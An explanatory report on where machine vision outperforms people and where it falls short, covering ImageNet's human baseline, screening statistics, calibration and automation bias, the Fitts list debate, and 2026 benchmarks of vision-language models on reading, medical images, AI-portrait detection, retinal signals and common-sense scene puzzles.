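# Where machine perception beats people, where it fails, and how to divide the work between them

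## What does it mean for a machine to see better than a person?

Machine perception is the use of software to work out what is in an image, a video or a sound recording. For images, it is also called computer vision. Computer vision programs read number plates, compare faces with passport photographs, mark suspicious spots on mammograms and find pedestrians in the path of a car. Nearly all of them are now learned systems, meaning their behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. People did these jobs first, so any proposal to give one to a machine, or share it with one, raises the question of how the two compare.

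Whether a machine sees better than a person depends heavily on the task. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models, general-purpose models that take images and text and answer in text. The best of them at reading text in images, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 98.1, while people scored 98.0. The same model failed a question in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a test of what people grasp from a scene without effort. The question showed a photograph of a library shelf and asked whether two more white books would fit. On all three attempts the model answered that there was too little space, although the existing gaps had room for both.

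### From pixels to a decision

A learned system receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. It multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function and repeats the process through many layers. The weights start random. During training the system processes many correctly labelled images, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error.

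In a typical classifier, the last layer produces one number, z, for each possible label. A function called softmax turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The score for label i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the labels. If a network produces 2 for "cancer" and 0 for "no cancer", the cancer score is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

To turn that score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a reader or system finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy people, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Any system can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every scan, so a claim that a system is more sensitive than a radiologist means nothing unless specificity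 is also reported.

Suppose a screening programme examines 1,000 scans, 10 of which show a cancer, with a system whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It finds 9 of the 10 cancers. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy scans. Of 108 alarms, then, 9 are real. Now move the same system, at the same threshold, to a referral clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer:

| | Screening | Referral clinic |
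|---|---|---|
| Cancers among 1,000 scans | 10 | 200 |
| Cancers the system flags | 9 | 180 |
| Healthy scans the system flags | 99 | 80 |
| Real cancers among the alarms | 9 of 108 (8%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |

The system is the same, but prevalence, the share of examined cases that have the target condition, has changed. When prevalence is low, even a small error rate among healthy people produces more false alarms than there are sick people to detect. With a higher threshold, the system might flag 8 cancers and 40 healthy scans. One alarm in six would then be real, but the system would miss a second cancer. Plain accuracy is a poor guide here because the original system gets 900 of the 1,000 screening scans right, while labeling every scan healthy would get 990 right without detecting any cancer.

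### Better than which people?

The best-known claim of superhuman vision dates from 2015 and concerns ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010, research groups competed each year to label images from a 1,000-category subset. A program could give five labels per image and was marked wrong only if none matched the answer key.

The human error rate of 5.1% in this contest came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, reports that this annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, at about a minute each, with 13 example pictures of every category available. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong, so the human error rate depended on who did the labelling and how long they had practised. It could also have been lower, since on 204 images that both people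 labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, missed 4.9% of those images.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported that six networks combined had an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure. The margin of 0.16 percentage points amounts to two or three photographs in a sample of 1,500, and sampling error alone could move the annotator's score by about one point either way. The paper warned that the result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, because machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. By 2017, the contest's last year for this task, the winning error had fallen to 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

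Fine distinctions, such as those between similar animals, accounted for 37% of the first annotator's errors (the categories include more than 120 kinds of dog). Another 24% arose because the annotator didn't know that the right category was on the list. Small or thin objects accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's. Still, the two missed the same image 30 times, compared with about five if their mistakes had been unrelated. Error consistency measures how far two observers get the same items right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

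The comparison also depends on which labels people count as correct. ImageNet allowed one correct label per picture, though many pictures show several things. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new human labels for the validation images and found that recent classifiers had improved substantially less than the old labels suggested. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) accepted several labels per picture and put the best human labeller's accuracy at 97.4%. Two leading models scored higher overall, but the person was slightly better on objects.

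Human scores also depend on who was recruited and how they were paid. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving visual puzzles, cautions that its averages come from internet workers paid at a given rate, and that more time pressure or a broader sample might change them. The human scores that Rasheed and colleagues use come from each benchmark's own report and need the same care. On medical images, the human score is 45.5 and GPT-6 Astra's is 86.0, but that gap is hard to interpret without knowing whether the people tested were doctors.

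### Putting both under like constraints

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that many of these comparisons are unfair because they confuse performance with competence, a mistake psychologists learned to avoid long ago. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they know something about gravity, but their poor motor control hides this knowledge when they drop their toys.

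Firestone proposes giving people and machines similar constraints or, where that is impossible, fitting the task to each. For example, some networks label a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle" with high confidence because they have to choose from a fixed list. The high score means only that this is the best label allowed. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, people's choices matched the networks' more often than chance would predict. Another team put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, and the doctored images that still fooled the networks also fooled people who saw them only briefly. Researchers have also fitted the task to networks. People's recognition drops sharply when an image patch shrinks past a critical size. Networks seemed to lack this drop when tested on patches that suited people, but showed it when tested on patches that suited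 networks.

Some differences remain after this treatment. Nine networks of the period stayed at or near chance at judging whether two abstract shapes were the same, a task in which people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Comparisons can also be unfair to models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither.

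Testing people and machines under the same constraints suits a scientist who wants to know whether the two see in the same way. For a hospital deciding what to buy, the fair baseline is its own radiologists working under their usual conditions. They may have earlier scans and the patient's history, and a test that takes these away to match the machine's constraints will understate how well they do at work.

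### When the conditions change and the two work together

Even a fair test measures performance only on the data it used. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use, such as images from a new scanner or a road under snow. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) measures the effect of a shift by scoring the same trained model on a standard test set and on a different one. People do about equally well on the original ImageNet test and on ImageNetV2, a later re-collection, while the accuracy of models falls by 11–14%. But *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of that fall to scoring against a single label, since more of the ImageNetV2 pictures have several valid labels.

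Calibration is the match between how confident an observer is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 scans a cancer score of 0.8, about 80 should turn out to be cancers. A change in prevalence alone can make the scores wrong. Suppose a system is well calibrated in the referral clinic above, where one patient in five has cancer, and is then used for screening, where one in a hundred does. If cancers and healthy tissue look the same in both places, a scan that scores 0.8 in screening has only about a 14% chance of being cancer.

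A person who works with such a system has to decide when to believe it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having evidence against it, or to stop looking because the machine found nothing. In the screening example, the first habit would send healthy people for further tests, and the second would leave the tenth cancer undetected. Human correction is the opposite case, in which a person who overrules the machine is right more often than wrong. Some systems use deferral, which means they pass a case to a person instead of deciding it. Human oversight is a legal or organisational duty to have a person able to monitor, overrule or stop a system, and an organisation can formally meet that duty whether or not the person's corrections help.

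Augmentation and complementarity are easy to confuse. Augmentation means that a person does better with a machine than without it. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, as the pair making a smaller error than either member alone. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of cases alone, a machine on 90%, and the doctor with the machine on 86%. This is augmentation but not complementarity, and on accuracy alone the hospital would do best to let the machine decide. A study that compares only doctors with and without assistance cannot show this, because it doesn't test the machine alone.

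### The old list and its critics

People wanted to sort tasks by whether humans or machines do them better long before there were learned systems. *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts (1951), listed 11 comparisons. In that list, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information and recalling it when relevant, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at acting quickly, applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. The report cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do.

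For decades, people were better than machines at perception. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *The Universal Robot* that computers were about level with people at chess and theorem proving, but a million times less capable at perception and movement in the real world. The observation that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and often the reverse, became known as Moravec's paradox. It has worked less well as a forecast than as a description, since recognising everyday objects is also easy for people and machines have become much better at it.

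Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected such lists altogether (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They objected that the lists treat abilities as fixed, and that automation transforms the work it leaves to people, who have to adapt their skills and routines. They thought it better to ask how to make people and machines get along. Bainbridge (1983) had already argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

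de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a simple approximation that still describes most automation. Theories of teamwork, they note, don't tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. They also show that the 1951 report had anticipated much of the criticism: it urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it fails, and it warned that pilots who lean on the autopilot may lose their skill. Fitts was harder on the list than they are, and in 1962 called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

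The objection that the list treats abilities as fixed is easy to answer by dating the list and continuing to test. It is harder to deal with the objection that dividing the work changes the task. If the screening system above checks every scan first and a radiologist reads only those it flags, the radiologist reads 108 scans, one in twelve of which shows cancer, instead of 1,000 scans, one in a hundred of which does. An error rate measured on the full set may not hold for the flagged scans.

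## Which recognition tasks do machines now do better than people?

A new Fitts list for vision could start with the comparison that Rasheed and colleagues published in September 2026. It covers 34 visual capabilities, from reading text to outlining organs on CT scans, and draws on 55 existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with fixed scoring rules. Six general-purpose models received the same images and instructions: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Each ran at the strongest reasoning setting that suited the task.

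The team found human scores for 16 of the 34 capabilities in the benchmarks' own reports. The best model outscores people on five of these. The table shows those five and three of the eleven on which people lead. GPT-6 Astra is the best model in every row.

| Capability | Best model | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 | +0.1 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 | +3.5 |
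| Visual mathematics | 92.5 | 78.7 | +13.8 |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 95.8 | +0.2 |
| Medical images | 86.0 | 45.5 | +40.5 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 | −21.9 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 | −11.3 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 | −58.2 |

Rasheed and colleagues favoured benchmarks on which current models still had room to improve. This left out many tasks that models had already mastered, so a random sample of visual tasks might show more wins for machines. Some of the wins also belong to only one model. All six models beat the human score on documents and charts and on mathematics, but only the best one did so on 2D spatial reasoning. The second-best, Qwen 3.8-Max, scored 89.1, well below people.

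### Who the people were

The human score for reading text matches the one in *InfographicVQA* (2021), a set of questions about posters that combine text, charts and pictures. Two volunteers each answered part of the test. Their score of 98.0 includes partial credit for answers that were a few characters off, and 95.7% of their answers matched exactly. The machine's lead of a tenth of a point over two people is effectively a tie. The strongest program in the 2021 paper scored about 27 on the same scale, so machines have still improved greatly in five years.

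The human medical score of 45.5 in *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) comes from senior medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams, not from practising doctors. The questions were also chosen to be hard. Starting from 10,868 exam questions with images, the researchers dropped those that examinees had found easy, then those that any of several basic AI models got right four times out of four. After further checks, 2,005 remained. Removing the easy questions lowers the human score, and the same students might do far better on an ordinary exam. The filter also lowered the scores of models from early 2025, but models have improved since then, while the human score has not changed.

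The questions come with patient records and test results, so answering them takes medical knowledge as well as reading the image. GPT-6 Astra's lead is good evidence that it beats students at hard exam questions, but almost no evidence about how it compares with radiologists at reading scans. Something similar probably holds for visual mathematics, because people who get a geometry problem wrong have usually seen the diagram well enough and made a mistake in the mathematics.

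In pathology, where the models do worst, the human score may overstate how well people perform. The images show melanoma, a skin cancer, and the task is to find each cell nucleus and name its type. In *A novel dataset for nuclei and tissue segmentation in melanoma* (Schuiveling, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a medical expert marked the nuclei and a skin pathologist corrected the marks. A second pathologist then independently checked 12 of the 310 image regions. The team measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked nuclei that are right with the share of true nuclei found, and equals 1 when both are perfect. The average F1 between observers was 0.83 with three broad cell types but fell to 0.54 with all ten, partly because some types were very rare (the 12 regions held two plasma cells).

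The human score of 82.0 in the table is close to the figure for telling three types apart. If the models had to tell all ten apart, the fairer human score would be about 54, and the gap would shrink from 58 points to 30. The models would still score below both pathologists and a specialist program, which scored 57.1.

### Understanding a picture and measuring it

Rasheed and colleagues distinguish between understanding content and measuring it precisely. General-purpose models do well at interpreting a scene, reasoning about it or picking out objects. They do badly when the output must be accurate in metres or pixels, stay consistent from one video frame to the next, or draw on specialist knowledge of fine detail. In 3D scenes, for instance, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8 at finding the object or place that a sentence described, compared with 46.5 for an earlier general model, but its error in reconstructing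 a scene's shape from several views was 2.3 times that of a dedicated program. On satellite images, the best model beat its reference at answering questions, 50.0 to 43.9, but scored 26.4 at locating small objects, compared with 75.5 for a specialist.

A general model restoring a damaged photograph can produce a picture that looks convincing but is wrong. When GPT-6 Astra, working with an image generator, brightened a dark photograph of a bowling alley, it turned four pins into five, added pins to an empty lane and changed the words on a banner. It averaged 17.7 decibels on restoration tasks, while a specialist program reached 30.7. Because the scale is logarithmic, that gap means its squared error was roughly twenty times as large.

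Most of these gaps are between general-purpose models and specialist programs. A hospital that wants a precise outline of a tumour, for example, can use a program built for outlining instead of a chatbot or a person. The need for precise measurement is a less reliable guide to where people are ahead, since they lead by 22 points at plain visual recognition, which involves no measuring. It doesn't fully explain the gaps between machines either. GPT-6 Astra beat the specialist programs at drawing boxes around objects (89.1 to 78.4) and tracing their outlines (81.3 to 77.0), both of which take some precision.

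The line does help explain a limit on machines' lead in reading documents and charts. *Chartography* (2026) tests models on charts that professionals use to make decisions, such as the growth charts paediatricians use to look up a child's height. To find the median height of a four-year-old girl, a reader has to pick the right curve from several similar ones, follow it to the right age and read across to the axis. The best set-up passed 45.0% of trials. *Chartography* attributes the failures more to trouble tying answers to the right place in the image and to each profession's conventions than to reasoning.

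Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon scored only slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on scientific images. It came first in Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a November test with 161 tasks, with 64% to Astra's 63%. A task counts only if the model gets it right on all three attempts, which lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score much more than Astra's. Both models solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi scored only 45%.

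The models in that test could write code to enlarge and measure the images, but extra inspection did not always help. In one task, they had to find the molecular weight of a faint protein spot on a gel. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the positions of the reference bands, calculated the weight from them, and also got it right. Grok 4.7 viewed images 20 times and got it wrong, apparently because it went by the printed label instead of the spot beside it.

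### Telling real faces from generated ones

A fairer comparison gives people and machines the same pictures and the same question. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. They took real photographs of 70 people and had two image generators, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, recreate each one in July 2025. They set aside the portraits of four people for practice, which left 198, a third of them real. In an earlier study, 1,667 adults had each judged 20 portraits from this collection, half real and half generated, after four practice trials with feedback. Nineteen models saw four practice portraits with the answers and then judged all 198, one at a time. The scoring gave real and generated portraits equal weight.

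People in their twenties got 88.5% right and those in their thirties 87.7%. After that, scores fell steeply, to 65.9% among people in their sixties. The best models of June 2026 reached 87.1%, about level with young adults. Four weeks later, the team tested five new releases, and two of them did better:

| | Real portraits recognised | AI portraits caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults of all ages | 85.7% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
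| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.3% | 100% | 88.6% |

Claude Fable 5's score, which looks no better than a young adult's, comes from its worst run. It averaged 91.9% over five more runs with different practice portraits, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1%.

The study's title adds that the models have not overtaken people's calibration. Kim and colleagues use "calibration" to mean the balance between the two possible answers, not the match between confidence and accuracy. The two leading models' confidence did match their accuracy well. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its score, and Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident. But each leaned toward one answer. Claude Fable 5 called almost a quarter of the real photographs fake, while GPT-5.6 Sol accepted one in eight generated portraits as real.

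Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from which answer the observer leans towards. The hit rate here is the share of AI portraits called AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real ones called AI. A function z turns each rate into a distance in standard deviations on a bell curve. Then:

- sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
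- criterion c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A criterion of 0 means no leaning, and a negative one means a leaning towards answering "AI". People in their twenties had an average d′ of 2.33, and every age group had a criterion near 0. GPT-5.6 Sol had a d′ of 3.13 and a criterion of +0.44, and Claude Fable 5 had a d′ of 3.41 and a criterion of −0.97. Under the usual assumption of two equal bell curves, an observer with Claude Fable 5's d′ and a criterion of 0 would get about 96% right. Claude Fable 5 got 88.6% right, and nearly all of the difference comes from its criterion. Cancer screening involves the same choice of threshold, which trades sensitivity against specificity.

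The conditions were not quite equal, though, and probably favoured the machines. Four in five participants used a phone, they could not zoom, and they saw the portraits at no more than 450 pixels wide, while the models received all 512. The participants were unpaid volunteers, many of whom found the test through social media. The portraits had also been online since August 2025, so some models may have been trained on them. The test covers only two generators, both from 2025.

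The answers were also unstable. Across the 19 models, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once when the practice portraits changed, though some of that was random variation between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy dropped to 84.5% with one set of practice portraits. The reasons the models gave were little help in deciding when to trust them. When a model mentioned overly smooth skin, its accuracy was 24 points higher than usual on AI portraits and 78 points lower on real ones, because models mostly mentioned it when they answered "AI", whether or not that was correct.

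### Signals that people had not noticed

A neural network can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which eye doctors had not known was possible. *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, a review, describes one of the first studies to show this, by Poplin and colleagues. They used photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, an American eye-screening programme. Their network told men from women with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years.

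No expert can check such an answer by looking at the photograph, so researchers compare it with a record made for other reasons, such as the sex and date of birth in the patient's file. For a prediction about heart attacks or strokes, they have to find out whether the patient later had one. Records contain errors too, but these don't depend on anyone's reading of the image.

Later studies found the same signal, though it was usually weaker. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians who wrote no code trained a network on 84,743 UK Biobank photographs. The network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs in an internal test, but in only 78.6% of 252 photographs from a referral hospital. Diseased eyes accounted for much of the drop, as accuracy was 85.4% in healthy eyes and 69.4% in eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit in the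 retina that gives the sharpest vision.

Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a mixed population of patients. Their networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 and age with an average error of 6.3 years, almost twice the error of Poplin and colleagues. They had trained the networks on the same kind of patients, so an unfamiliar population can't explain the weaker results. Disease may obscure the signal, or everyday clinical photographs may be of lower quality. The AUC for sex rose to 0.90 with scans that record the retina's layers in three dimensions.

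People can measure at least part of the signal. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which the same researchers combined known features of the retina, such as the angle of its blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the colour around the disc. A simple statistical model using these features reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Women's discs were more oval, and one of their retinal arteries ran closer to the fovea. Each difference is small, and doctors have no reason to learn them because they don't need to guess a patient's sex from the retina.

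The result for heart disease is more useful but much weaker. Poplin and colleagues' network predicted major cardiovascular events with an AUC of 0.70. It could also estimate age, sex and, less well, smoking, which all affect the risk of heart disease and which a doctor can find out by asking. Some of the network's accuracy may therefore come from information the clinic already has. To show that the photograph adds something, a study would have to compare predictions based on those facts alone with predictions based on those facts and the photograph.

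### What the winning tasks have in common

The tasks that machines clearly do better than people share four features: the question is fixed in advance, someone can check the answer, there are many labelled examples to learn from, and the useful cues are too fine or too numerous for a person to judge by eye. Comparing two photographs of a face and looking for cancer on a mammogram both have all four.

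Checkable answers give training a target and also let us discover when a machine is better than people. The answer key for the portrait test recorded which pictures came from a generator, so it didn't depend on human judgment. The answer key for the melanoma images is the pathologists' own marking, so a program that detected more than they did would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them. Some human leads may therefore come partly from how the test was made, and better answer keys, such as chemical stains that identify cell types, could change the result.

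The number of available examples depends largely on how much work it takes to label them. UK Biobank had already recorded each participant's sex, so the clinicians got their 84,743 labels without extra work. An expert had to go over the melanoma nuclei by hand, and the public part of that collection has 206 image regions. A shortage of examples reduces accuracy most for rare cell types. One program that Schuiveling and colleagues trained on all ten types reached an F1 of about 0.7 for tumour cells and lymphocytes, the two most common, and 0.10 or less for plasma cells, neutrophils, epithelial cells and dying cells. Four labelled portraits were enough for general-purpose models to beat young adults, but those models had already learned from a great many images, and their makers don't disclose which ones.

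People still count better than machines, although counting has the first three features: the question is fixed, the answer is easy to check and labelled pictures are cheap to make. But the objects are usually in plain view, and a person can point at them one by one. GPT-6 Astra counted better when Rasheed and colleagues gave it tools and it marked the objects one by one before adding them up, which raised running costs by at most a fifth.

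## What do people see at a glance that machines still miss?

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested what people conclude from a scene beyond what it directly shows, whereas counting objects requires only what is in the picture. One picture shows a wheeled robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air, and the question is what would have to happen for it to move by itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered that it would need power and a program telling its motors to turn the wheels, but didn't mention that someone would have to flip it over first.

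The test has 522 questions, 288 about photographs and 234 about silent video clips. Human annotators wrote them, and three reviewers in turn had to approve each one. The reviewers rejected questions that people could answer by zooming in, questions that needed expert knowledge and questions on which people disagreed. Only 15% of the 3,466 questions written for the test were kept.

People and models answer in their own words. Each question has a list of points, usually just one, and a correct answer must include all of them. Claude Opus 5, which isn't shown the pictures, marks each answer by comparing it with a reference answer that a person wrote. When two models from other companies marked a sample of the same answers, each pair of markers agreed more than 95% of the time.

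Twenty people took the test and got 93.1% right. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, and 20 of the others got less than 40%.

| What the question is about | Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause (what just happened, what comes next) | 134 | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Space (what fits, what is within reach) | 176 | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Social life (who is in charge, what someone intends) | 110 | 89.1% | 46.1% |
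| Unstated patterns and consequences | 102 | 89.2% | 55.6% |

Social questions were the hardest area for 21 of the 25 models. The questions can rarely be answered from their wording alone. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, mostly by guessing on questions with two possible answers.

The same model does far better on tasks that most people find very hard. It scores 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Researchers call this unevenness jagged intelligence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time.

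Scale AI, the data-labelling company that built the test with Elorian, keeps a public ranking. In late October 2026, Scale Labs listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%, which is within the margin of error of GPT-6 Astra's score.

### How a person gets the answer

One photograph shows draught horses pulling ploughs across a stubble field, and the question is whether the chains are bearing a plough's weight. A loose chain sags, while a chain under load is almost straight. These chains are straight, so they are under load. Elorian reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the chains were slack. GPT-6 Astra's explanation applied the right rule but wrongly described the chains as drooping in curves.

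Another picture shows people around a light aircraft in a hangar, and the question is whether they are visitors or crew preparing it. The reference answer is "crew", because the aircraft's access panels are open, which suggests that someone is working on it. The same three models answered "visitors" every time. A person has to notice the panels and also know what open panels usually mean. The evidence is weaker than with the chains, since an aircraft on public display can have its panels open too.

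The library shelf, where GPT-6 Astra's answer was that two more white books wouldn't fit, is also less clear-cut than it looks. The question is about the space between a light blue book and a separator. There is a gap there and another further left, and the reference answer makes room by pushing the leaning books upright and to the left. People who have shelved books would think of this. GPT-6 Astra's answer took into account only the gap next to the separator, which is defensible on a strict reading of the question.

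Some other reference answers are also debatable. One question is what caused a pile of debris in a picture, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell from the picture. GPT-6 Astra's answer was that an earthquake had probably toppled the gravestones. A person who made the same guess would also have failed.

But unclear questions can't explain most of the gap. People matched the reference answer on 486 of the 522 questions, and on 85.7% of the 63 they felt unsure about. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of another. If 42% of the reference answers here were wrong, people could hardly have matched so many of them unless they made the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. Such shared mistakes are most plausible on questions about feelings and intentions, and Guo and colleagues treat scores on those questions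 as agreement with the annotators, not as the truth about the people in the pictures.

The scores also don't show that people answer at a glance. Guo and colleagues describe the skill as fast and automatic, but they measured accuracy, not response time. Half of the video clips last more than 76 seconds, and the longest lasts 28 minutes.

### Where the answers go wrong

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by main cause. In 53% of them, the model misread something the picture shows, such as which way a person is facing or how large a gap is. In another 41%, it missed or misread something the picture only implies, such as what a person wants. In only 5%, it got the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion. The two most common causes were overlooking the decisive clue (21%) and mistaking an object, a person or a person's role for another (20%).

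Two-thirds of the models' errors on photographs were about things in plain view, while 57% of their errors on videos were about things the clip only implied. In 28% of all video errors, the model had overlooked the decisive clue. Most of the models receive only still frames from each clip, which explains some of the video errors. GPT-6 Astra got 33.8% of the video questions right with at most 10 frames per clip and 51.7% with up to 500.

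The 5% attributed to faulty logic may be too low. Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture. GPT-6 Astra's answers average about 40 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so it is hard to tell how it reached them. If a model sees a scene correctly but reasons badly and then describes it wrongly, the mistake looks like an error of perception. The chains are a clearer case, because GPT-6 Astra stated both the rule and the false observation.

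Models from different companies often fail in the same way. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. But on 27 questions about what is within reach, GPT-6 Astra got 22% right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 59%, although Claude Opus 5.5 scored nine points lower than GPT-6 Astra on the whole test. The difference is only ten answers, but it suggests that at least some of these failures are specific to particular models rather than common to machine vision in general.

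### More thinking and a closer look

Most current models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Raising it from lowest to highest improved GPT-6 Astra's score by about 11 points, Claude Opus 5.5's by about 6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by about 3. But on questions about what had happened earlier, GPT-6 Astra fell from 64% to 50% when the setting went up one step. That drop is only seven questions out of 50, each tried once, so it may be chance.

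For 388 of the questions, Guo and colleagues also ran four models inside Claude Code and Codex, programs from Anthropic and OpenAI that let a model write and run code. The models could then enlarge parts of a picture, measure it or pull more frames from a video.

| Model | Alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.4% | 59.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.8% | 51.3% |
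| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4% | 35.8% |

The two Claude models gained much more, but they also searched longer, typically taking 57 to 72 steps per question compared with 14 to 18 for the OpenAI models. Part of the difference may therefore come from the program rather than the model.

Tools help most when the clue is small or brief. In one 20-minute film, a man approaches a couple, and the question is what he noticed. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra wrongly answered that the woman was looking at him through her opera glasses. With tools, it laid out frames from the film on a single sheet, found the right few seconds and enlarged those frames, which showed that the woman had dropped her handkerchief.

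Enlarging a photograph doesn't help the models judge depth, because the enlarged image is still flat. They often treat things that overlap in the picture as if they were lined up in the real scene. Across the four models, this error occurred 102 times without tools and 101 times with them, while cases of an overlooked clue fell from 154 to 110.

In one question, a picture shows a light bulb hanging above a bald man, and the task is to work out whether the bulb would land on him, in front of him or somewhere else if it fell. You can tell that it would land behind him because the light makes the top of his head shine but casts no shadow under his chin. Claude Opus 5 got this right on all three attempts without tools. With tools, it found the centre of the bulb by measuring pixel brightness and drew a vertical line down the picture. The line passed through the man's head, so the model answered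 that the bulb would hit him. It had considered that the bulb might be hanging half a metre behind him, but rejected the possibility.

### Puzzles from children's books

People had a similar lead on a different kind of test nine months earlier. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 388 visual puzzles of 22 types, based on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of child development. The puzzles include mazes, tangled lines, folded paper and pictures with one odd shape. Sixteen adults with university degrees did all the puzzles and got 94.1% right, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%.

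Gemini 3 Pro was worst at tasks that need no knowledge. Adults made no mistakes when counting the blocks in a drawn stack where some blocks were hidden behind others, but the model got 20.5% right. In another puzzle, winding lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The model switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

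The comparison with children rests on a much smaller test. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to 20 children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school, during a 45-minute lesson. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points, or four puzzles, below the six-year-olds. It did better than the three-year-olds, although the paper's summary says that leading models fail at tasks that even three-year-olds solve effortlessly. Most of the other models scored well below the three-year-olds.

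That gap narrowed quickly. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.5% on the same 388 puzzles, less than four points behind adults, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. These scores come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* and the news site ProPakistani, which republished its results.

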